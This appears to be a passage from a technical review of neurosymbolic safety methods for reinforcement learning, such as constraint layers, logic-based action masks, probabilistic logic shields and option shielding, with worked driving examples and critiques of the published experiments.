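As with an SPL, the developer should therefore keep the measurements fixed. The developer should also check in advance that the rules permit at least one output for every possible input. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, use a solver to run this check on the constraints they generate. The two motorway rules would fail the check because they permit no output in cases like the 15 m gap.

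### When the permitted region has several parts

A layer for linear inequalities can only enforce a formula whose permitted region is convex. The eight short clauses of the motorway formula meet this condition, because each forbids one side of a single limit and together they permit a box. A clause that forbids "gap below 20 m and speed above 10 m/s" permits any state with a gap of at least 20 m *or* a speed of at most 10 m/s, and this L-shaped region is not convex. The 2024 package allows "or" between labels but not between inequalities, where most of the longer motorway clauses would need it.

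Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended the layer to these cases. For one variable, an "or" typically forbids an interval of values, and the layer moves any value in that interval to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a merging car must either drop behind another vehicle, with $a\le-1$, or pull ahead of it, with $a\ge 2$. A command of 0.4 becomes −1, and a command of 0.6 becomes 2. If the network's output wavers around 0.5, the car alternates between braking and accelerating, even though every command obeys the rule.

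Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that their layer's output always satisfies the constraints, provided that the constraints can be satisfied. They tested the layer on five programs that generate synthetic tables, using five datasets. Without either this layer or an older linear one, more than half of the generated rows broke a constraint in 13 of the 25 combinations of program and dataset. No rows did with the new layer, but with the linear layer more than half still did in five combinations.

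Preparing the layer that provides this guarantee can produce an enormous number of derived constraints. Buleshnyi and colleagues found that this step timed out on the two more heavily constrained of their four groups of numerical tasks. Where it finished, the corrected predictions were less accurate than uncorrected ones. An exact solver, which finds the nearest permitted output, improved accuracy in all four groups. This comparison may favour the solver because the benchmark can create its correct answers with the same kind of repair. On ROAD-R, by contrast, the correction with the fewest changes lowered accuracy. *DisjunctiveNet*, also from 2026, instead solves an optimisation problem to project the output onto a union of regions with flat sides.

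### Consistent, true and safe

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues write that requirements define the "safe output space" of a model. A shield layer guarantees that the output meets these requirements, but the output can still be false and dangerous to act on.

ROAD-R's requirements apply only to boxes that the detector has drawn. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the detector draws no box, no requirement is broken, so a detector that never finds anything satisfies all 243. If the detector does draw a box around the pedestrian, it can label it "green traffic light" without breaking a requirement. Correction can also make a true output false. If a cyclist brakes in front of the car and the detector correctly outputs "cyclist" and "braking", the layer has to delete one of the two labels to satisfy the requirements.

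*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) calls the missing property symbol correctness, which means that the facts a network passes to a logic layer match the real ones. If a network misreads a handwritten 3 and 5 as 2 and 6, a logic layer that adds them still outputs the correct sum, 8, so checking the answer doesn't reveal the error. Finding such errors in a car requires independent evidence about the road, such as data from a second sensor.

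Even true labels would not establish that an action is safe, because ROAD-R's requirements do not describe the effects of actions.

### Shaping the policy near a limit

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) deals directly with the effects of actions. It trains the policy to steer away from a limit on the state, rather than correcting the network's outputs or projecting them onto a set of verified actions. The limit must be affine, meaning that a weighted sum of the state variables has to stay at or below a fixed number, written $Cs\le d$. For a speed limit of 33 m/s, $Cs$ is the speed and $d$ is 33.

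The method has four steps:

1. Mark off a buffer just below the limit, where $Cs$ lies between $d-r$ and $d$. It must be too wide to jump over in one time step. For a car that accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and acts ten times a second, $r$ must be at least 0.3 m/s.
2. Force the policy network to be affine inside the buffer, so that its action there is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. An existing algorithm called POLICE does this by adjusting the network's biases.
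3. Approximate the system's motion in the buffer with an affine model, and estimate $\varepsilon$, a bound on the model's error in the rate at which $Cs$ changes.
4. Train the policy until, at every corner $v$ of the buffer,

$$C f(v,\mu(v))\le -2\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu(v)$ is the policy's action and $f$ the resulting rate of change of the state. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 m/s², the car must be slowing by at least 0.4 m/s² at each corner.

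Checking the corners is enough because everything inside the buffer is affine. At the corners, the approximate model's rate of change is at most $-2\varepsilon+\varepsilon=-\varepsilon$. Every other point in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, so the same bound holds there. The real system differs from the model by at most $\varepsilon$, so its rate of change is at most zero. The speed cannot rise inside the buffer, so it cannot cross the buffer.

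Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. In 500 runs, the arm never crossed the surface, and it reached the target in 93.4% of them. The best competing method that accounted for the surface always reached the target but crossed the surface in 13.8% of runs. When the researchers kept the affine buffer but trained without the penalty for violations, the arm avoided crossing the surface in only 41.6% of runs. The network's shape guarantees compliance only if training meets the condition at the corners, which it may not do.

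The proof also assumes that the system is deterministic, that it starts on the safe side of the limit, that there is only one limit, and that $\varepsilon$ is not an underestimate. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is estimated from sampled motion, so a rare effect that the samples miss can invalidate the guarantee. The number of corners is also an obstacle, because a box-shaped buffer in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ of them, which is 1,024 for the arm's ten state variables but over a billion for thirty.

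For driving, the most restrictive assumption is that the action directly affects how fast the limited quantity changes. A speed limit meets this condition because acceleration changes speed directly. The learned minimum gap of 18.83 m does not, because acceleration changes the gap only by first changing the speed. A two-second rule, which requires a longer gap at higher speed, would meet it because braking immediately shortens the required gap. But the actual gap also depends on the driver ahead, whose behaviour isn't deterministic.

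## Action masks built from logic: DRLSL and neuro-symbolic action masking

If a car chooses among a few manoeuvres instead of an exact acceleration, a designer can enforce a rule with an action mask. The designer then has to decide which manoeuvres to forbid in each situation. Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) used hand-written rules for this in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, and called their method DRLSL (deep reinforcement learning with symbolic logics).

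Their agent drives on a motorway with three lanes in each direction, among vehicles that repeat movements recorded in highD. It can keep its lane, move left or move right. The rules use first-order logic, which can express relations between objects, such as "some vehicle is ahead of the car and in the same lane", so one rule covers any number of vehicles. The researchers wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are lists of facts and rules.

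The program divides the car's surroundings into eight sections (front, front right, right and so on) and works out which of them contain a vehicle. It then applies three rules:

- The car may move left if there is a lane to the left and no vehicle in the left-hand sections.
- The car may move right if the same holds on the right.
- The car may always keep its lane.

The agent chooses only from the resulting list, even when it explores at random. It is a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The only baseline is the same DQN without the rules.

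### Why the list is never empty

Because the car may always keep its lane, this mask never runs out of actions. But keeping the lane is safe only if the car can always brake in time, and a separate set of rules controls its speed. When there is a vehicle ahead, the acceleration is

$$a=\frac{v_f^2-v^2}{2(d-c)}\ \text{ if } d>c,\qquad a=\frac{-v^2}{2d}\ \text{ if } d<c,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle ahead, $d$ the gap and $c$ a critical gap. The left-hand formula matches the other vehicle's speed by the time the car has used up the spare distance. The right-hand one stops the car within the gap.

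Neither formula limits how hard the car can brake. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and another driver cuts in 20 m ahead, inside the critical gap, the formula gives −22.5 m/s². That is more than twice the acceleration due to gravity, and no ordinary car can brake that hard. The third rule keeps the mask from failing but doesn't make the manoeuvre safe.

The lane-change rules have a different weakness. They check whether a section is free now, but not whether it will stay free. Suppose a section counts as free when no vehicle is within 50 m. A car 60 m back in the left lane and travelling 20 m/s faster would draw level after three seconds, before a four-second lane change is finished. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff instead check the planned lane change against every position the other vehicles could occupy, and a verified fail-safe controller takes over when no safe action exists.

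### Clean training, then tests without the mask

Sharifi and colleagues trained both agents for 1,500 episodes on an 840 m track. The masked agent never collided or left the road, and its reward levelled off after about 500 episodes. The plain DQN took about 970 episodes and remained unstable.

Much of the plain agent's trouble came from leaving the road. The penalty for this fell from 100 points at the start of the track to 20 at the end. The agent lost an average of 60.1 points per episode to these penalties, so it must have left the road in at least 60% of its training episodes. A rule about where the lanes are removes that problem immediately. The study didn't test an agent with only this rule, so it doesn't show how much the rules about other vehicles contributed to the faster learning.

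For the tests, the researchers ran 50 episodes in each direction with varying amounts of traffic.

| | Left to right: DQN | Left to right: DRLSL | Right to left: DQN | Right to left: DRLSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Departures from the road | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 204 | 43 | 115 | 38 |
| Time steps to finish | 657 | 592 | 684 | 603 |

These tests ran with the safety rules switched off to make the comparison fair. The table therefore measures what the network learned while the mask was on, not how well the mask works.

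The DRLSL agent collided five times in 100 episodes. Sharifi and colleagues say most of these collisions were unavoidable, because the recorded vehicles can't react to the added car and sometimes drive into it. But this could also have happened in training, since a mask on lane changes can't stop a car behind from hitting the agent, and the 1,500 training episodes had no collisions. Training used a single recording, so the traffic in it may have been easier.

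The researchers also credit the rules for keeping the car on the road in the right-to-left tests, even though the rules were switched off in those tests. The car more likely stayed on the road because the agent had learned to change lanes less than once per episode. The agent can't have learned from experience that leaving the road is bad, because during training the mask blocked any action that would have taken the car off it.

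The training algorithm makes this gap in experience worse. As printed, it adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\hat Q$ a periodically updated copy of the network. The maximum runs over all three manoeuvres, including any the rules forbid in $s'$. The agent never takes those, so no experience corrects a value that is too high, and the error can spread to the values of permitted actions. Anyone who removes such a mask after training is relying on estimates that nothing has checked.

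### What the claim of avoiding unsafe actions rests on

The 2023 abstract claims that the method avoids unsafe actions in both training and testing. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2026), repeats the claim.

The claim is true almost by definition for training, since the rules define which actions are unsafe and prevent the agent from choosing them. It is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results for testing, in which a car without its safety rules had five collisions.

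The collision count in training is better evidence, because the rules don't define what a collision is. It covers 1,500 episodes of at most 840 m each, or up to 1,260 km in total. By the rule of three, zero collisions over that distance would be compatible with a rate of one every 420 km. This calculation assumes that the episodes were independent, but they all used the same recording. The program received every vehicle's exact position from the drone data, so the experiment didn't test grounding.

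The same group also tried to learn such rules. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi and Fallah, 2023) used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover a set of positive examples and exclude the negative ones. One learned rule was that moving right is unsafe if the section to the right is busy or is not a valid lane. The researchers made up and labelled the 1,024 example states themselves, marking 768 as unsafe. This is exactly the three-quarters share we would expect if the states cover the four combinations of busy and valid equally and the labels follow this rule. The program found the rule in under half a second, but it recovered what the researchers already believed rather than what recorded drivers do.

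### Learning the facts instead of the rules

DRLSL takes its facts from a program with access to every vehicle's position. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Utrecht University present NSAM, which starts from raw input, such as an image, and learns the grounding while the agent trains.

One of the tasks is a small Sudoku. The agent sees the board as a picture with handwritten digits and isn't told which numbers it contains. It writes one number per step, and no number may appear twice in a row or column. A 5×5 board has 125 propositions of the form "this cell holds a 3" and 125 possible actions. The designers supply a domain constraint $K$, which states which boards are possible, and a precondition for each action. For example, $K$ says that no cell holds two numbers, and the precondition for writing a 1 in a cell is that no other cell in its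 row or column holds a 1.

Before training, a compiler turns $K$ into a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a constraint circuit like those in semantic probabilistic layers. The inputs to each "or" gate in the PSDD have weights that add up to 1. The probability of a complete set of facts $m$ is the product of the weights along its path through the circuit. Any $m$ that breaks $K$ has probability zero, whatever the weights are.

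A neural network $g$ then sets the weights from the raw state $s$, so each new picture gives a new probability distribution over possible boards.

To train $g$, the researchers don't label the digits. They record only whether a step broke the rules: $y=1$ if neither the state before the action nor the one after it violates $K$, and $y=0$ otherwise. The diagram gives the probability that an action's precondition holds,

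$$\hat P(a\mid s)=\sum_{m\,\models\,\text{pre}(a)}\Pr(m\mid g(s)),$$

by adding up the probabilities of all boards on which the precondition is true. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[y\log\hat P(a\mid s)+(1-y)\log(1-\hat P(a\mid s))\big].$$

Suppose the agent writes a 1 that breaks the rules. The loss is 2.30 if $\hat P$ was 0.9, but only 0.11 if it was 0.1. Training therefore shifts probability towards boards that already had a 1 in that row or column. The label doesn't identify which cell held the earlier 1, so $g$ has to learn this from many such labels.

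When the agent acts, it uses only the most likely board,

$$\hat m=\arg\max_m \Pr(m\mid g(s)),$$

and masks every action whose precondition is false on $\hat m$. PPO trains this masked policy after each episode, with $g$ held fixed during the update. Every 1,000 steps, $g$ gets its own round of training on the stored labels.

Preconditions let the agent learn about related moves from one mistake. After training on a single illegal move, PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty method described earlier, became less likely to repeat that move, while NSAM also became less likely to make three related ones. Preconditions can also spread an error, because one misread digit changes the mask for every action that depends on that digit.

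### Four puzzles and no roads

The researchers tested NSAM on four domains, none of which involves road traffic: Sudoku, a picture version of Sudoku, N-queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another) and graph colouring (giving neighbouring points different colours).

They compared it with six methods on 16 tasks. Plain PPO and Rainbow, an extended DQN, have no safety component. PPO-Lagrangian and RC-PPO use costs. KCAC uses compiled knowledge to restrict combinations of actions, and PLPG learns a soft mask. The table covers five of the tasks, with the final reward before the slash and the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation after it.

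| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | KCAC | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku 5×5 | −5.2 / 100 | −5.3 / 100 | −0.5 / 94.9 | −3.3 / 18.3 | 2.7 / 4.3 |
| 10 queens | −0.6 / 100 | −1.0 / 100 | −0.8 / 100 | −1.6 / 98.2 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | −2.3 / 100 | −2.1 / 100 | 0.3 / 85.4 | −2.1 / 11.2 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Picture Sudoku 2×2 | 1.2 / 60.0 | 1.1 / 25.0 | −0.4 / 32.2 | −0.5 / 16.1 | 1.2 / 6.1 |
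| Picture Sudoku 5×5 | −2.2 / 100 | −2.5 / 100 | −2.9 / 88.5 | −1.4 / 53.7 | 0.8 / 2.5 |

NSAM had the fewest violations on all 16 tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of episodes, and the highest or joint highest reward. Part of this large improvement comes from the preconditions, which plain PPO and the cost-based methods lack. The study also did not test an agent with a mask built from the true board. Such a mask is easy to write for ordinary Sudoku, and the comparison would have shown how much of the remaining error comes from grounding.

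Some violations may instead occur because the agent has run out of legal actions. If it puts its first queen in a corner of a 4×4 board, it can no longer place all four. It eventually has no legal square left, so a correct mask forbids every action. The published algorithm has no step for this case.

Violations were most frequent early in training, when $g$ was untrained and the mask was often wrong. The agent has to break some rules during training because the method, like a training penalty, learns from violations.

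To test the diagram, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary three-layer network that predicts the facts without enforcing $K$. They report, with learning curves, that performance became highly unstable. The logical structure evidently helps $g$ learn from such sparse labels. But they don't report how often the inferred board matched the real one, and the labels aren't always enough to determine this. If two propositions appear only together in one precondition, such as "A and B", swapping them leaves every label and every mask unchanged.

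### When the most likely state is wrong

NSAM guarantees that the inferred facts never contradict $K$ and that they satisfy the chosen action's precondition. It does not guarantee that the facts are true. If they are wrong, the mask can permit a dangerous action or remove a safe one.

Take an invented driving example with two propositions, "the light is green" and "the light is red". The constraint says that they can't both be true. Driving on requires green, and stopping is always allowed. In low sun, the network produces these probabilities:

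| Green | Red | Probability | Driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | – |
| yes | no | 0.55 | permitted |
| no | yes | 0.40 | forbidden |
| no | no | 0.05 | forbidden |

The most likely state is green, so the mask permits both actions and leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. The remaining 0.45 probability has no effect. If the policy drives on with probability 0.8 and the network's estimates are accurate, the car enters the junction without a green light with probability $0.45\times0.8=0.36$. The mask would be the same if green had probability 0.99, but it would forbid driving on if the 0.55 and the 0.40 were swapped.

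A mask based on the most likely state can permit an action whose precondition is probably false. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.40 to green, 0.35 to red and 0.25 to neither, green is the most likely state, so the car may drive on despite an estimated 60% chance that the light isn't green. NSAM calculates the relevant probability, $\hat P(a\mid s)$, in training but doesn't use it in the mask.

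The problem grows with the number of facts. If a network reads each of 25 cells correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it reads the whole board correctly only about 28% of the time. A mask could instead keep the uncertainty and weight each action by its chance of being safe, as probabilistic logic shields do.

### What a driving version would still need

In NSAM, the agent learns the grounding and the policy, while the designers supply the propositions, the constraint, the preconditions and a way to detect violations. Baert and colleagues (2023) instead learned the rule and could read the features directly from the data. Combining the two approaches would mean learning both the rule and the grounding, and an error in one could hide an error in the other. The Utrecht researchers name unknown or incorrect constraints as future work.

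The constraint $K$ also defines both which states the diagram can represent and what counts as a violation. A driving version would need a separate formula for each, because if $K$ included a minimum gap, the diagram could not represent a gap that is too short. Applying a driving rule to perceived facts in a semantic probabilistic layer causes the same problem.

Traffic also makes the labels less informative than in Sudoku, where the board determines whether a move is legal. The same lane change in what looks like the same situation may go well 99 times and cause a violation once, because another driver behaves differently. The loss above is smallest when $\hat P$ equals the observed frequency, here 0.99. The most likely state would then normally be one in which the lane change is allowed, so the mask would permit it every time, including the time it causes a violation.

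## Probabilistic logic shields: weighting actions by their chance of being safe

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probability of each action by the action's chance of being safe, so a risky action becomes less likely but usually remains possible. This takes uncertainty about the state into account, whereas a mask based on the most likely state treats a light that is probably green like one that is certainly green.

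Earlier shields, such as those in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), enforce a temporal-logic rule exactly. Building one requires at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and the shield then classifies every action as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues object that noisy sensors rarely justify such a strict division.

### From uncertain facts to a reweighted policy

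The shield is a program in ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts and rules can have probabilities. It combines the policy network's action probabilities, a second neural network's probabilities for facts about the surroundings, and handwritten safety rules.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) describes the team's driving example, in which a car approaches a red light with another vehicle to its right. The second network gives a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. Under the rules, accelerating with an obstacle in front leads to a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards an obstacle on either side leads to one with probability 0.4.

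Accelerating therefore causes a crash with probability $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ and is safe with probability 0.28. The shield reweights the policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)},\qquad P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The denominator is the chance that an action drawn from the original policy is safe, which is 0.592 here.

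| Action | Original probability | Chance of being safe | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

If every action's probability of being safe were 0 or 1, this formula would reduce to ordinary masking. As with semantic probabilistic layers, a compiler turns the program into a circuit in advance.

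The rules in the example are flawed because they give "do nothing" a safety of 1, but a moving car that does nothing will roll through the red light. The method calculates correctly from the rules it is given, even when those rules are poor.

A learned rule could replace a written one. In the earlier motorway example, the car is 21 m behind another car at the same speed, and the learned minimum gap is 18.83 m. Suppose the radar's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m. Accelerating would shrink the measured gap to 19.5 m, so the chance that the true gap stays above the minimum is about 0.75. That chance is 0.985 for holding speed or starting to change lane, and almost 1 for braking. The shield then lowers the probability of accelerating only from 0.50 to 0.43, whereas a hard mask that allowed for a radar error of 1 m would rule out accelerating.

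### What the theorem says

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. Draw an action at random from $\pi$ and let $X$ be its chance of being safe. The original policy's safety is the average $E[X]$, and the shielded policy's safety is $E[X^2]/E[X]$. Since $E[X^2]$ equals $E[X]^2$ plus the variance of $X$,

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)=P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)+\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}.$$

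Variance is never negative, so the shield can't make the policy less safe by this measure. In the example, the shield raises the chance of a safe action from 59% to 76%. That leaves a 24% chance of a crash in a single decision, even though the car could have braked, which the rules consider perfectly safe.

The shield leaves the policy unchanged when all actions are equally dangerous, because the variance in the formula is then zero. Only the ratios between the actions' chances of being safe matter, so chances of 0.002 and 0.001 have the same effect as chances of 1 and 0.5. This keeps the policy defined in many situations where a mask would have no action left, but the car then chooses among almost certain crashes the same way it would choose among much safer actions. A designer could monitor the formula's denominator and switch to a fallback when it gets too small.

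"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the shield's own facts and rules. If the second network gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.01, the theorem still holds and the car may well accelerate.

### Training against the shield

The theorem compares the shielded policy with the original one, which keeps changing during training. If accelerating earns enough reward, the network can learn to outweigh the shield. Suppose it gives accelerating a probability of 0.9 and braking 0.1. The shielded policy then accelerates with probability 0.72, and the theorem still holds. The network can't outweigh a hard mask, because the mask multiplies the probability of a forbidden action by zero.

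Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective,

$$L=-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s),$$

which is zero only if the shielded policy is certain to act safely. They call the combination probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), and it was one of the baselines in the Sudoku and N-queens tests described earlier. Training adjusts the network through the shield, which avoids the mismatch between proposed and executed actions described earlier. The program also rates every available action at each step, so the network can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

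The paper also states that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. But the policy gradient theorem it cites supports only the weaker conclusion that training converges to a policy that small changes can't improve.

### Results in a racing game

The driving test used a simplified version of Car Racing, a game in which a car must complete a lap without driving onto the grass. The car can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Sensors detect grass in front of the car, on its left and on its right. If there is grass on only one side, the rules forbid the car to turn towards it or to accelerate.

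Yang and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with a conventional shield that rejects unsafe actions. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The rewards and violations in the table are scaled, and violations are cumulative from the start of training. The "noisy" sensors are neural networks with an accuracy above 99%.

| Method | Smoother track: reward | Smoother track: violations | Curlier track: reward | Curlier track: violations |
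|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| PLPG, perfect sensors | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| PLPG, noisy sensors | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

PLPG cut violations by 65% to 70% compared with plain PPO, but never eliminated them, even with perfect sensors. The rejecting shield mostly did worse than no shield. Yang and colleagues attribute this to inertia, which the sensors don't measure. A fast car that stops accelerating next to the grass can still slide onto it, but the rules always treat braking and doing nothing as safe.

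The researchers also trained agents with only one half of the method. On the smoother track with perfect sensors, the reweighting without the penalty left violations at 0.58, close to plain PPO's 0.60. The penalty without the shielded gradient cut them to 0.14 and earned more reward than the full method (1.00 against 0.62). Much of the improvement in this game therefore seems to come from the training penalty, although the full method had the fewest violations in the other three racing set-ups.

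In a second game, Stars, an agent collects stars on a grid and avoids fires that don't move. With deterministic moves and perfect sensors, PLPG and the rejecting shield both had a violation score of 0.00. One-step rules are enough there because the agent can always stop before it enters a fire.

### A danger that lies beyond the next step

Because a car can't always stop in time, a one-step check can let it enter a state with no safe action left, as in the first motorway example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. This is safe at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may have too little room to stop.

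Suppose the car is 50 m from the light at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and can accelerate or brake at 3 m/s². It can still stop in time if it holds its speed for a second, but if it accelerates for that second, it will have 34.5 m left and need 48 m to stop. A one-step shield gives both actions a safety probability of 1 because neither breaks a rule within the next second, so it leaves the policy unchanged.

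A one-step shield can make the whole journey more dangerous. Suppose accelerating has a one-step safety of 1 but leads to a state where every action has a 50% chance of a crash. Braking has a one-step safety of 0.9, because of a car close behind, but leads to a state with no further danger. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability completes the journey safely 70% of the time. The shield raises the probability of accelerating from 0.50 to 0.53, which lowers the chance of a safe journey to 69%, even though the theorem holds in every state along the way.

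Looking further ahead inside the program is possible but quickly becomes expensive. Yang and colleagues tried it in a version of Pacman with moving ghosts:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – |

Adding a second step of lookahead helped a great deal. Adding a fourth made a single evaluation take 27 seconds, and the table has no result for it. The program also needs a description of how the ghosts move, so looking ahead requires a model of the environment, which the method was designed to avoid.

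### Rating a whole manoeuvre

Ascari and colleagues extend shielding to a longer time horizon by applying it to options instead of single actions. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". It consists of the states in which it can start, a policy that picks the individual actions, and a probability $\beta_o(s)$ that it ends on reaching state $s$. A high-level policy chooses an option, which then runs until it ends.

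They define the safety of an option $o$ as the expected product of the one-step safeties along the way:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=E\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T_o$ is the number of steps the option takes. The shield then reweights options by the same formula that it used for actions.

The product is a true probability only if the risks at different steps are independent once the states and actions are known. Suppose a sensor gives a 10% chance that there is an obstacle ahead, and the option drives towards it for ten steps. The product is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. But the same obstacle accounts for the risk at every step, so the true chance of being safe is 0.9, which the product underestimates here.

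The safety of an option also has a recursive form. After one step, the option either ends or continues from the next state $s'$:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=E\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\big(\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

Ascari and colleagues prove that if the option always ends within $N$ steps, exactly one set of values satisfies this equation for all states. Under the same condition, they prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guesses between 0 and 1 produces these values after at most $N$ rounds. The proof uses the fact that the guesses only matter while the option is still running.

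Take the car accelerating towards the light, with one-step safeties of 1, 1 and 0.3 over three steps, and start with a guess of 0.5 for each state. The first round corrects the last state:

$$(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)\to(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.3)\to(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.3)\to(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.3).$$

After three rounds, the value at the start reflects the danger at the junction. If the high-level policy gave this option and a perfectly safe one equal probability, the shield would lower the dangerous option's probability from 0.50 to 0.23.

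Each round averages over everything that could happen next, which requires a model of the environment. To do without one, Ascari and colleagues train a safety critic, a table or neural network that holds an estimate $\hat P$ of each option's safety. They update it after every observed step by temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate towards a target that is partly based on another estimate:

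$$\begin{aligned}
y&=P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\big[\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big],\\
\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)&\leftarrow\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)+\eta\,\big[y-\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The ProbLog program provides the one-step safety, and $\eta$ is a step size. An option's safety doesn't depend on how often the high-level policy chooses it, so the critic can learn alongside that policy, or before it from data that another policy collected.

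### Two maps in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues ran their tests in *LogiCity* (2024), a simulator of a grid city in which first-order rules govern cars, ambulances and pedestrians. In its original driving task, the agent follows a given path for more than 40 steps and chooses at each step whether to stop or to drive slowly, normally or fast. Other road users react to the agent, and their mix differs between training and testing, so the agent has to learn rules that still work when the mix changes.

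The new experiments are much simpler. The agent can move left, right, up or down, or stop, and its start and goal are always the same. It observes its coordinates and whether it is school time. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when there are pedestrians on the shortest route. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, and a violation ends the episode. Each of the four options drives to the next junction in one direction.

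- **Large Map:** a 43×43 grid with eight pedestrians at school time and a military zone that is always forbidden. The safe route is a long detour.
- **Stochastic Map:** a 23×23 grid with three pedestrians. At each step there is a 30% chance that the car repeats its previous move, which imitates inertia.

The researchers ran every method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. On the Large Map, the shielded agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. When the critic learned online alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options but no safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. In tuning runs with three seeds, the Lagrangian agent averaged 773 violations, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

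The agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations on the Large Map but never learned to reach the goal. Neither did plain PPO without options, whereas the unshielded agent with options did. The options evidently enabled the agent to learn the long detour, and the critic made the learning process safer.

On the Stochastic Map, all methods found the goal, so the comparison between shields is fairer. The agent with a pretrained critic had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield, and the agent with an online critic had 75% fewer. The one-step shield fails here because its sensors cover only the neighbouring squares. By the time a pedestrian appears on one of these squares, the car may already be moving that way, and simulated inertia can carry it forward whatever the shield does.

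Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct, the sensors are noise-free and the options are given. With exact sensors and these rules, every one-step safety probability is either 0 or 1, so the experiments don't test the feature that distinguished the 2023 method, its handling of uncertain facts. They also don't test new places. The Large Map has fewer than 3,700 combinations of position and school time, and the pedestrians always stand in the same spots, so a critic can memorise where the danger is.

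The near-zero violation figure for the pretrained critic appears to cover only policy training. Any violations that occurred while gathering the critic's data would be additional, and they would matter far more on a road than in a simulator. An option also keeps control until it ends, so a shield that acts only between options can't respond if a child runs into the road halfway to the next junction.

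### Why the critic gives an estimate and not a bound

The fixed-point theorem applies to the exact calculation, which averages over all possible next states weighted by their true probabilities, but the critic learns only from the steps that happened. If an option causes a crash once in a thousand runs and the critic has learned from a hundred runs, there is a 90% chance that none of them included a crash. The critic's estimate will then be close to 1, and the method adds no margin for outcomes missing from the data.

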